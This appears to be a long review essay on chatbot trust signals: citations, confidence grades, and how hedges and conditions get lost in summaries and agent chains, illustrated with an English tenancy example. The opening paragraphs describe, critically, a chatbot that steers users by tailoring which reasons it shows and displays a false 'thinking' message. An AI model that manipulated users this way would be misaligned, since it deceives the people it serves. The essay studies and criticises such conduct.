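A more basic objection is that such a chatbot steers its users. It selects reasons to push the user toward or away from an answer, so a doubter and a believer get different cases for the same answer. The signal also changes with the user's mood, even when the evidence stays the same. The "thinking" message was false, because no extra thinking took place. A company that wanted people to use its chatbot more could keep the reassurances for doubters and drop the cautions for believers.

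Srinivasan and Thomason say they do not condone manipulation and recommend telling users when an AI is modelling their trust. Disclosure would help, but it would not reveal the reasons the chatbot left out. The pause is easier to defend because it withholds no information and does not favour either answer. A chatbot could also make both sets of reasons available to everyone and use its estimate of each user's trust only to decide which to show first.

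### Different tasks need different help

The decision itself may also affect what people look for in advice. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 American adults advice on money decisions that differed in stakes, uncertainty and how easily someone could verify the advice. These differences mainly affected judgements of risk and safety. The style of the advice had broader effects, even though the recommendation stayed the same. People preferred advice that sounded like a financial planner's, even without a label naming the source. Participants only said how they would act, so the results may not reflect real reliance.

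*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on two very different tasks. One hundred people worked out the missing panel in visual puzzles, and another 80 answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. In both experiments, the researchers chose problems on which the AI was right 60% of the time. The table shows how often participants' final answers were right.

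| What participants saw | Visual puzzles | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | Not tested |
| The AI's answer only | 53.5% to 60.5% with any form of AI help | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | No significant difference from the answer alone | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | Not tested | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 60.5%, not significantly different from the answer alone | 47.0% |

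On the puzzles, the AI's answer accounted for most of the improvement, and nothing the researchers added to it made a significant difference. On the logic questions, AI-written explanations helped. People who saw them accepted 89% of the AI's right answers, compared with 63% for people who saw the answer alone. When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations found the right answer 48% of the time, compared with 28%. Accuracy on the logic questions was lowest when people saw probabilities, which participants had rated the clearest form of help on the puzzles.

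The experiments differed in more than the task. The logic explanations came from ChatGPT-5 and the puzzle explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and each version had only 20 participants. But the task could plausibly matter too, because a logic question contains everything needed to judge an argument about its answer, so a reader can check each step against the text. A tenant who reads an explanation of "two months" can't do that, because the explanation may be logical and still rely on a law that has changed.

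## Tying a signal to evidence the user can inspect

A tenant who doubts a chatbot's answer of "two months" needs a source to check it against, such as the government page that lists current notice periods. An evidence-attached signal should lead the tenant to that page. But many chatbot answers only mention evidence, and a link may point to a page that doesn't exist, doesn't contain the claim, or is out of date.

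### Mentioning evidence and showing it

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) distinguish between words that suggest evidence exists, material the user can inspect, and ways for the user to ask for more.

| What the answer offers | Example | What the tenant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Words that suggest evidence | "According to official guidance, your landlord must give two months' notice" | Nothing yet |
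| Material to inspect | A link to the government's guide for tenants | Read the guide |
| A way to ask for more | "Shall I check the rule for your kind of tenancy?" | Say yes, or ask for a source |

A follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" may give the tenant no new evidence, because the same chatbot answers it and may repeat the outdated law.

Biswas and Lin looked for these features in 489,283 exchanges, each made up of one answer and the user's next message, from two public collections of chatbot conversations, the latest from October 2025. In 368,644 of the exchanges, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of these answers, 31.9% appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority, while 1.33% contained a web address. Answers that appealed to an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address.

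Both percentages need correcting because a program found the appeals to authority by matching word patterns. When a person reviewed about 20 of the flagged answers, only two-thirds were real appeals. At that rate the true share would be about 21%, plus any the program missed.

The web addresses are the bigger problem, because the collections don't preserve everything users saw. The ChatGPT and Gemini records have no field for sources displayed beside an answer. Perplexity is a search service that normally attaches several sources to each answer, but only 0.5% of its saved answers contain a written address. A stricter search found wording that resembled a citation in 10.3% of Perplexity's answers, and 39.8% of those had no source in the record. Many users probably saw links that the collections lost, and anyone who reads a saved conversation later may lose them too. The ratio of 24 appeals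 to every address is therefore probably too high, but counting phrases like "research shows" would clearly be a poor way to measure how much evidence a chatbot provides.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the qualifying answers. They checked an answer by asking for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?") and challenged one by disputing it ("It's four months now"). When an answer appealed to authority, checking was 18% more common and challenging 7% more common, relative to accepting the answer. In a rougher analysis, the increases for answers with web addresses were 73% and 86%.

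Links might give people evidence to object with, or chatbots might supply links mostly on contested subjects. The records can't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't show who clicked on a link, so someone who opened one and was satisfied is counted as having accepted the answer without checking. The features of an answer only weakly predicted what the user did next, scoring 0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

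### Whether the source exists, supports the claim and is reliable

A link can fail in several ways, and passing one test says little about the others.

| Question | How a link attached to "two months" could fail |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The chatbot made up the address |
| Does it support this claim? | The page is about the notice that tenants give landlords |
| Is it reliable? | The page gives two months for landlords, but dates from 2025 |

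Invented sources have caused the most public trouble. *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper about an automatic fact-checker, cites Damien Charlotin's database, which listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content by November 2026. In September, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed requiring a human to verify the authorities and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

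Existence is also the easiest of the three to test, since a program can try the link. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program fetched every cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the sentence citing it. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. The share of citations that supported their sentences ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

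These figures are probably somewhat too low. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and they counted uncertain cases as failures. The models are also no longer the newest.

More worryingly, the citations got worse as the models searched more. As the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of its citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The scores for working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92%, so a reader who glanced at the links would have noticed no change. Jacovi and colleagues' test would catch this kind of failure, in which the system gets worse but the signal looks the same.

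Other measurements of support vary widely:

- Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that 56.7% of the cited statements in its AI Overviews had support on the cited page.
- Wu and colleagues found that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026).
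- Xu and colleagues judged about 11% of 98,020 claims insufficiently supported, according to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026).
- Du and colleagues found citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

These figures come from different systems and subjects and use different definitions of a claim, so averaging them would be meaningless. Even in the best result, about one citation in seventeen lacks support. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* also describes a possible reason. When van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents, they found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the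 statement.

A supported claim may still come from a bad source. The survey reports that between 71.4% and 86.3% of the sources chat assistants used were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. Some unreliable pages exist specifically to influence chatbots. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) cites research showing that Russian disinformation had reached Western AI systems. Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in the top five ordinary search results and favoured commercial health publishers over universities and governments. The cited pages scored lower than the ordinary results on four of six measures of credibility, such as naming a qualified author.

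Agnoli and colleagues also compared the Overviews with criteria that doctors had written for each question, and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the statements. The tenancy question shows how this could happen. A chatbot that faithfully cites a page from 2025 scores perfectly on support but gives the tenant the wrong notice period, while one that correctly says four months but links to the wrong page scores badly on support. A company can still use measures of support to check whether a tenant who follows a link will find the claim there, but they don't replace checking whether the claim is true.

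Google's AI Overviews were also more likely to lack citations where errors could do more harm. They had no citations for 17.6% of the questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high-risk, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones.

### Grades that come with reasons

Medicine and military intelligence both have older systems that keep evidence and its grade together, unlike a link, which provides only the evidence, or a percentage, which provides only the grade.

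Reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence about a treatment's effects as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate each outcome separately, so a drug could have high-certainty evidence that it prevents strokes and low-certainty evidence about a rare side effect. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then adjust the rating.

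| Reasons to lower the rating | Reasons to raise it |
|---|---|
| Flaws in how researchers ran the studies | A very large effect |
| Results that conflict | Larger effects at larger doses |
| Studies of different patients, treatments or outcomes | Biases that would have hidden the effect, not created it |
| Too little data | |
| Signs that some results went unpublished | |

The reviewers record their reasons next to the rating, and a chatbot could do something similar for each claim in its answer. It might rate "your landlord needs a legal ground" as high and "the notice period is four months" as low, explaining that the tenant hasn't said what the ground is and that two government guides give different figures. The tenant could then see that finding out the landlord's ground and asking again would get a better answer, which they couldn't learn from "Confidence: 55%" alone.

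Tests suggest that GRADE improves agreement between raters more than it improves prediction. Mustafa and colleagues (2013) asked 25 people to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Agreement between two raters rose from about 0.3 to about 0.7, where 1 would be perfect. Gartlehner and colleagues (2016) used 160 bodies of evidence to test whether grades from an American version of GRADE predicted which estimates would hold up as more evidence arrived. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58 on a measure equivalent to AUROC, barely better than chance (0.5). Estimates with high grades held up less often than experts expected, and those with low grades more often.

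A chatbot's GRADE-like grades would still need testing against outcomes, as percentages would. Written reasons also let users check whether the basis for a grade applies to them. For example, a tenant who knows that the chatbot lowered a grade because it assumed an English tenancy can tell whether that assumption is correct.

The Admiralty code, which NATO forces use for intelligence reports, grades the source and the information separately. A letter from A to E rates the source, from completely reliable to unreliable, and a number from 1 to 5 rates the information, from confirmed by other sources to improbable. F and 6 mean that the officer cannot judge.

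Rating the source separately from the information suits the tenancy question. An online copy of the Housing Act that stops at March 2025 is a respectable source, but its information is now wrong. A forum post that correctly gives four months is a weak source, but government guidance confirms its figure. A single score would have to average the two ratings or pick one. The code also has grades for "cannot judge", so a blank never has to mean both "unchecked" and "fine".

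In practice, people find it hard to keep the two ratings apart. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied reports from a US Army exercise and found that most had matching ratings, such as B with 2 or C with 3. Samet (1975) asked American officers how likely reports with different ratings were to be true. The officers disagreed widely about what the ratings meant and gave more weight to the number than to the letter. A chatbot that rated sources and claims separately might have the same problem, especially if one language model produced both ratings together. Computing them from different evidence would help. The source rating could depend on who publishes the page and when they last updated it, and the claim rating on whether independent pages agree. Websites that copied the same guide would not count as separate confirmations.

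### What happens when answers come with sources

The best experimental evidence that sources help comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 Americans eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an answer to each question from Theta, an invented chatbot that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

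| Attached to the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

When Theta's answers had nothing attached, participants agreed with the wrong ones more often than the right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's errors often matched what participants already believed.

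Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, widening the gap between the two by 16.2 points. Well-targeted hedges had about as large an effect in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment, but providing sources didn't require knowing beforehand which answers were wrong. Unlike randomly placed hedges, a signal with this effect improves accuracy no matter how often the chatbot is right.

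Ordinary chatbots nearly always explain their answers, though, so the last row of the table should be compared with the second. Adding sources to an explained answer widened the gap by 7.6 points, mostly by reducing agreement with wrong answers. This effect is still useful but less than half as large.

The sources were also better than a typical chatbot's. Kim and colleagues took them from Perplexity and found that all were real and relevant, and that they tended to be accurate. If many citations don't support the chatbot's claims, people who open them will learn less, and sources that repeat the chatbot's error could mislead them further.

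Even without sources, three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers gave participants a clue, because they contradicted themselves. One said that Brazil had more than two-thirds of the continent's people, then put the populations at 213 million and about 430 million. Participants relied less on these wrong answers than on those with consistent explanations. Three examples are very few, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. But a chatbot that shows its figures gives readers a chance to notice when they don't add up, and a program could look for contradictions and point them out.

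### Putting the evidence beside the answer

Kim and colleagues' participants opened a source for only 22% to 28% of the answers that included sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tried to make evidence easier to check. They asked 208 people to evaluate an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Two evidence documents were on the same screen, each in a box that opened with one click. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

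This time 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. That gap of almost 38 points is far larger than any in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

The evidence can't be credited with all of this effect, because every participant had access to the documents and there was no comparison group without them. "Do more research" was also an easy answer, since it carried no penalty and participants didn't have to do the research. And participants were there to judge claims, with up to five minutes for each, unlike most people using a chatbot. The experiment does show that people will open evidence when it is close at hand and they have a reason to look.

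Some participants also saw an explanation of the AI's verdict or of its uncertainty. Neither kind had a detectable effect on how often people used wrong verdicts, unlike explanations in many earlier experiments. Both kinds quoted the evidence, and some participants said they noticed when an explanation and the documents didn't match. But explanations reduced how often people opened all the documents, from 83% of the time to between 55% and 57%. Skipping documents saves effort when the explanation summarizes them well, but it could also let a misleading explanation go unnoticed.

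The researchers left publishers' names off the documents to keep participants' opinions of particular outlets from affecting the experiment. Participants complained about this and tried to guess the sources from the formatting and language. Some treated statistics as a sign of quality. People with the same habit might trust a chatbot more when it writes "84% of landlords give two months' notice", whether or not the figure is real.

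### The objection that nobody clicks

Critics object that most people never open source links and may trust an answer more just because the links are there. There is evidence for both claims. Warren and colleagues report a click rate of about 7% in an earlier experiment with medical questions. Biswas and Lin cite research in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, several participants said Theta seemed more credible simply because it gave sources. When a wrong answer came with sources but no explanation, participants' average confidence in their own final answer was 5.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.92 without sources. Yet 68% of those shown the sources had ended up agreeing with the wrong answer.

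Yet agreement with those wrong answers fell by 10 points. If the whole effect came from the 28% of cases in which participants opened a source, agreement must have fallen by about 36 points in those cases, which is plausible if the page contained the right answer. Warren and colleagues suggest that the benefit may have come more from the credibility of the linked sites than from their contents. But credibility alone should have made people agree more with wrong answers as well as right ones. The time people spent also suggests that reading mattered. Sources added about 11 seconds when Theta was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong, perhaps because participants were trying to resolve a conflict they had found.

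So low click rates limit the benefit of sources without eliminating it, but that benefit may go mostly to people who were already going to check, rather than to those who need it most. Yazan (2026) found that people relied on a chatbot even when they could also search the web, and that whether they checked depended mainly on their existing views of chatbots, not on the answer. Some checked everything and others trusted the chatbot by default. The conversations that Biswas and Lin studied were similarly uneven. In a tenth of those with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned 70% or more of the answers. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, too, the people who used the evidence most tended to be those who trusted the AI least.

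In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested ways to get people to check what an AI tells them. They told 477 participants that they were trying out an AI health assistant, which gave them false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. The assistant was either highly conversational or less so, and it had one of four verification options: none, a small icon warning of possible errors, an optional button for checking the information, or a button participants had to press before continuing.

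McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people trusted the more conversational assistant more, even when its claims were absurd. An icon was not enough to counter this. Credibility fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those who had the button pressed it.

People who chose to press the button may already have been suspicious, which could explain part of the difference. The assistant was also always wrong, so the experiment could not show whether checking would restore people's confidence in a right answer. Each participant sent only one prompt, whereas a tenant might have to press a compulsory button 20 times in an afternoon. That would probably be annoying, and people might learn to press it without reading. It would make more sense to require a check only when an error would have serious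 consequences, such as when the tenant is about to move out.

Moving the evidence next to the claim is less intrusive than adding a button. If the chatbot quoted "usually 4 months" from the government's guide directly under "two months", the tenant would see the conflict without clicking anything.

### Cues that are cheap to fake

Whether users read evidence or just notice it, they are responding to what Q. Vera Liao and Sundar (2022) call trustworthiness cues. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* describes how users learn about a system's real qualities, such as its ability, only through these cues. Cues can come from the content the AI produces, information about how the system works, or the way people interact with it. Users may think carefully about a cue, but they often apply a rule of thumb, such as "it has references, so somebody did the research".

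On this account, people will always use shortcuts, and designers are responsible for choosing cues that make those shortcuts work. Liao and Sundar propose two standards. A cue is "warranted" if it reflects how trustworthy the system is, and "expensive" if an untrustworthy system would find it hard or costly to display. The second standard resembles signalling in economics, where a long guarantee is good evidence of a sound product because the maker of a bad one could not afford to honour it.

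Language models have made many familiar signs of care easy to produce. A page of fluent prose with references used to take work, so it was some evidence that the writer had taken care. A model can now produce one in seconds, whether or not it has retrieved any sources.

| Cue | What it takes to display it on a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| "According to official guidance" | Nothing |
| A working link to a relevant page | Very little, since most models find relevant pages even when the pages don't support their claims |
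| A grade with written reasons | Little, if the same model writes both |
| A quotation that the model typed | Little, since a model can misquote or invent |
| A passage that a separate program copied from the page | More, because the page must contain those words |
| A check by an outside organisation that publishes its errors | Most, because the organisation risks its own reputation |

A program that copies passages from a source can rule out invented quotations. According to Onweller and colleagues, Anthropic already offers developers a tool whose citations point to the exact characters in a source document. A chatbot could still quote a sentence out of context, though, and Warren and colleagues warn that such selective evidence could be highly persuasive. For example, a genuine passage about the notice tenants must give would look like convincing support for the answer "two months", even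 if the user had asked about landlords.

The penalty for faking a cue also depends on who checks it. A model faces no penalty for inventing a court case, but lawyers who cited invented cases did once judges started looking up the citations. Tenants seldom have anyone to check a chatbot's sources for them. A housing charity or regulator could do this by sampling the chatbot's answers each month, following the links and publishing how many supported the claim and were up to date. This would give some benefit even to tenants who never open a source.

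## Keeping evidence and conditions attached when an output is reused

A good chatbot would ask the tenant where they live and why the landlord wants them out. It might then make five claims: the tenant has an assured periodic tenancy, the landlord needs a legal ground to evict them, wanting to sell is such a ground, the landlord must use a section 8 notice, and the notice period must be at least four months. Each claim could come with a confidence of 95%, a link and a note that it applies to private tenants in England in December 2026.

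The tenant sends a summary to a flatmate, who pastes it into a housing group's shared notes. Months later, the group's AI assistant uses the notes to draft a letter for someone else. People act on the answer at every stage, but the confidence, links and conditions may no longer be attached to it.

### Five claims merged into one score

Some of the loss can happen before the answer leaves the chatbot. A company that wanted to show a single number might average the five confidences and print 95%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are right is much lower:

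0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Nearly one such answer in four would contain an error.

In practice, the claims probably aren't independent, because if the chatbot has mistaken a lodger for a tenant, all five are wrong. Suppose there is a 4% chance of that mistake, the claims are otherwise independent, and each is still right 95% of the time overall. All five are then right about 91% of the time. If the claims were always right or wrong together, the figure would be 95%, and if no two errors ever occurred in the same answer, it would be 75%. The developer can't work out the correct figure from the five confidences alone and has to test whole answers.

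An average also hides a weak claim. Four claims at 99% and one at 79% average 95% too. If the weak one is the notice period, a tenant who only wants to know that period needs to see the 79% figure.

A similar problem arises when one score covers several qualities of an answer. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of a system on 300 questions about renting in New South Wales, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model. Legal experts counted a response as trustworthy only if it got the law right, had evidence that supported it, and was right to answer instead of asking for more facts or referring the person elsewhere. The version with the most safeguards was only slightly more accurate than the version with the fewest (84.0% compared with 82.3%), but 82.3% of its responses were trustworthy, compared with 58.7%. Two other versions had the same accuracy,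 83.7%, but 72% of one's responses were trustworthy and 78% of the other's.

### A summary that drops "in England"

The tenant's summary might read "landlords have to give four months". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied this kind of broadening in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for conclusions that were in the present tense, recommended an action, or applied to a whole category without saying how many of its members were covered. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of the models' summaries of them, contained such a conclusion.

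| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Experts' summaries for a medical journal's readers were not significantly broader than the original articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries of the same articles than in the experts' summaries.

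The test is strict, since it counts a change from "was" to "is", and a broader conclusion may still be true. These models are also old now. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones and measured changes in how certain a text sounded. When Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote scientific findings as news, it changed the certainty in 55.7% of cases, more often raising it than lowering it. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1% of cases, but about two-thirds of those changes lowered it. When the models paraphrased radiology reports, the changes both made to certainty usually raised it.

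Telling models to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing unsupported helped only partly, reducing the rate of changes in news rewriting from 64.3% to 41.9% across five mostly smaller models. Another model judged the certainty in these tests. Its judgements matched the human average better than a typical person's did, but people agreed only weakly with each other.

Some kinds of hedge may also be lost more easily than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening the transcripts of Japanese videos mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal ones survived better.

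None of these studies covers legal advice, and there seem to be no published figures for how often summaries leave out where or when a rule applies.

### Copying the text

When the flatmate pastes the answer into the shared notes, words such as "probably" and "in England" survive, but amber highlighting, a percentage shown on hover and a row of source icons may not. A screenshot preserves the badge and the colours but disables the links.

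Nobody seems to have measured how often copying removes trust signals. The closest evidence comes from Biswas and Lin's collections of saved conversations, which lacked many of the source links users had probably seen. Putting the most important conditions in the sentence itself would be safer, as in "In England, as of December 2026, a landlord who wants to sell must give at least four months' notice."

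### When another AI reads the answer

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task, often using text from another agent. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes chains in which each agent sees only the previous agent's text, without a source or confidence level. In its example, one agent gives a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, and the next uses the wrong figure to calculate a yearly increase of 8.3%. The housing group's assistant could similarly turn "four months" into a moving date. Someone who read only "you can stay until 14 April" couldn't tell which notice period the assistant had used.

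If the notes no longer mention England, the assistant also has to guess which country's law applies. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that chatbots base such guesses partly on the language of the question, which won't distinguish Glasgow from London. It would be better to ask the user. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives a model answer for a tenant with broken heating, in which the chatbot asks for the tenant's location and the date they gave notice before stating any deadline.

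In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured what information survives when one agent briefs another. They wrote 36 scenarios containing facts, such as times and names, and phrases that limited how to use them, such as "not confirmed" or "do not include in the final report". They scored survival from 0 to 1, with partial credit for phrases the summary weakened.

| Length of the briefing | Facts | Limiting phrases |
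|---|---|---|
| No strict limit | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.88 to 0.95 |
| 40 words | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.71 to 0.92 |
| 25 words | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.53 to 0.69 |

The ranges cover three or four models. Many of the limiting phrases were about privacy, so the scores don't measure the loss of hedges alone. They do show that short briefings can keep almost every fact while losing many of the conditions.

Claims can lose their original meaning when they are reused repeatedly. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through five agents in turn. The available evidence neither supported nor contradicted the claims, and the agents received no new evidence, but each had to write a "concise verified summary". After five steps, 63% of the claims kept their original meaning when the same small model was used for every agent, and 31% did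 when each agent used a different model. When each claim came with a record of its source, evidence, support status and history, the figures rose to 97% and 96%.

The records may have worked partly by encouraging the models to copy the claim exactly. In the chain of different models, the first three agents made no measurable changes. An assistant drafting a letter would have to reword the claim, so it might distort it more. One model also returned complete records only 65% of the time.

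It helps to go back to the original evidence. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), most of the loss in chains of agents occurred when each summary was based on the previous one. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) looked at tasks that an agent could do without stored notes but failed with them. In 52% of these failures, the agent followed a note that was wrong or didn't apply to the task, misused a note, or followed one note and missed a better one. The proposed remedy is to link each note to the events behind it, so that the agent can check whether the note applies.

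### When the law changes

An answer can become wrong even if its text and links stay the same. Before the eviction rules in England changed, the government published *Giving notice to evict tenants* to help landlords prepare. It gave 1 May 2026 as the start date for the new rules and referred landlords to older guidance for "the current law". Anyone who follows that advice in a saved copy today will read outdated rules.

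Because the date was public, a chatbot that answered "two months" in April could have added that the answer would lapse on 1 May, except for notices already served. According to MyLawyer's *Renters' Rights Act (England)*, landlords could serve the old section 21 notices, which required two months for most tenancies, until 30 April. A landlord who had served one could still start a possession claim afterwards. A tenant asking in May about an April notice therefore needed the old rule, so the signal should have depended on the date of the notice as well as the date of the question.

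Other changes come without warning. If a rule has a 1% chance of changing each month, and any change makes the answer wrong, an answer that is 95% likely to be right today will be 84% likely to be right in a year. It will fall below the curious tenant's 90% threshold in the sixth month. The tenant about to move out needs 99%, so they should check it today. A single expiry date can't suit both tenants, but the answer's date and an estimated rate of change would let each work out when to check.

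How often people rely on saved chatbot answers after the facts have changed is another thing that nobody appears to have measured.

### A record for each claim

A small record attached to each claim could preserve most of what these steps remove. The record for the notice period might look like the example below, which uses invented confidence figures and dates.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A landlord who wants to sell must give at least four months' notice |
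| Supporting passage | The relevant lines of *Grounds for possession*, copied exactly, with a link |
| Scope | Private tenants in England, excluding lodgers and students in halls |
| Date | Applies to notices from 1 May 2026; page checked on 1 December 2026 |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Who estimated it and how | The developer, from tests on English tenancy questions in November 2026 |
| Lapses | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the page changes |

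Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested a simpler version with four labelled lines for the claim, its source, its certainty and its date. AI models had to condense several notes into as few as 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved some sign of a claim's uncertainty or source 30% of the time when the note had labels, and 14% when the same information was in brackets after the claim. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%. Making the bracketed text longer didn't help. Labels are therefore worth using, although much of the information was still lost under such tight word limits.

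Labels helped least when sources disagreed. This matters for the tenancy question, because two government guides give different notice periods. A record with room for only one source couldn't show this disagreement, so records should allow several passages, including any that conflict with the claim.

The entries also have to be right. Wang and colleagues gave agents a list of who was allowed to see each fact. With a correct list, their two main models leaked nothing in 48 attempts each. When the researchers reversed the entries, the models leaked 44 and 38 times. A claim record with the wrong scope could similarly make a Scottish tenant more confident in an English rule.

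Somebody must also decide which to trust when a summary and its records conflict. In *Confidence Debt*, the blogger lambpetros describes a project that used AI to trace technical requirements to code. According to a polished report, every requirement had a proper match, but many of the detailed entries pointed to the wrong code. The project then adopted the rule that raw evidence outranks summaries.

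### Content Credentials and nanopublications

Two existing formats could carry parts of such a record. Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), are signed data about where a file came from and how people or programs edited it. They are best known for images and video. A nanopublication is a small, machine-readable publication that usually contains a single scientific claim, its origin, and details of who published it and when.

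| What the record needs | Content Credentials | Nanopublication |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and supporting passage | Possible as custom data | The claim is the core, and the passage can go with its origin |
| Scope | Possible as custom data | Possible if the author expresses it formally |
| Date and author | Time of signing and identity of the signer | Time of publication and identity of the author |
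| Confidence and method | Possible as custom data | Possible, but optional |
| When the claim lapses | Possible as custom data | Possible, and the author can publish a replacement or retraction |

Nanopublications are a closer match than Content Credentials because they are about claims rather than files. But someone has to translate each claim into formal terms, and a language model doing this could drop the condition "in England" as easily as one writing a summary.

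A digital signature can show who vouched for a record and whether anyone has altered it since. It doesn't prove the claim is true or stop anyone from removing the record. Many websites strip attached data from uploaded images, and a sentence copied out of a signed document loses the signature. An invisible watermark can reconnect some images with their credentials, but a short sentence has little room for one. A visible link to the record would survive ordinary copying, though the next person could delete it.

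### Who would read the records?

Five claims with seven fields each would give the tenant 35 entries to read for an answer of two or three sentences. Few people would read them all, since most don't even open source links. The record could then work like a "Verified" badge, reassuring people who never read it.

People who read the details of an answer's support may still use the answer in the same way. lambpetros reports that PaperTrail, a tool that shows which claims in an answer have support, made people trust the answers less but did not reliably change how they edited them.

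Programs are better suited to reading records. The housing group's assistant could compare the scope and expiry date of each claim with the new tenant's situation and warn the tenant only when they didn't match: "This rule is for England, but you live in Glasgow." The tenant would read one sentence instead of 35 entries. A claim without a record would need a separate warning.

The group could test the arrangement by planting a few expired records in its notes and counting how many the assistant or anyone else noticed.
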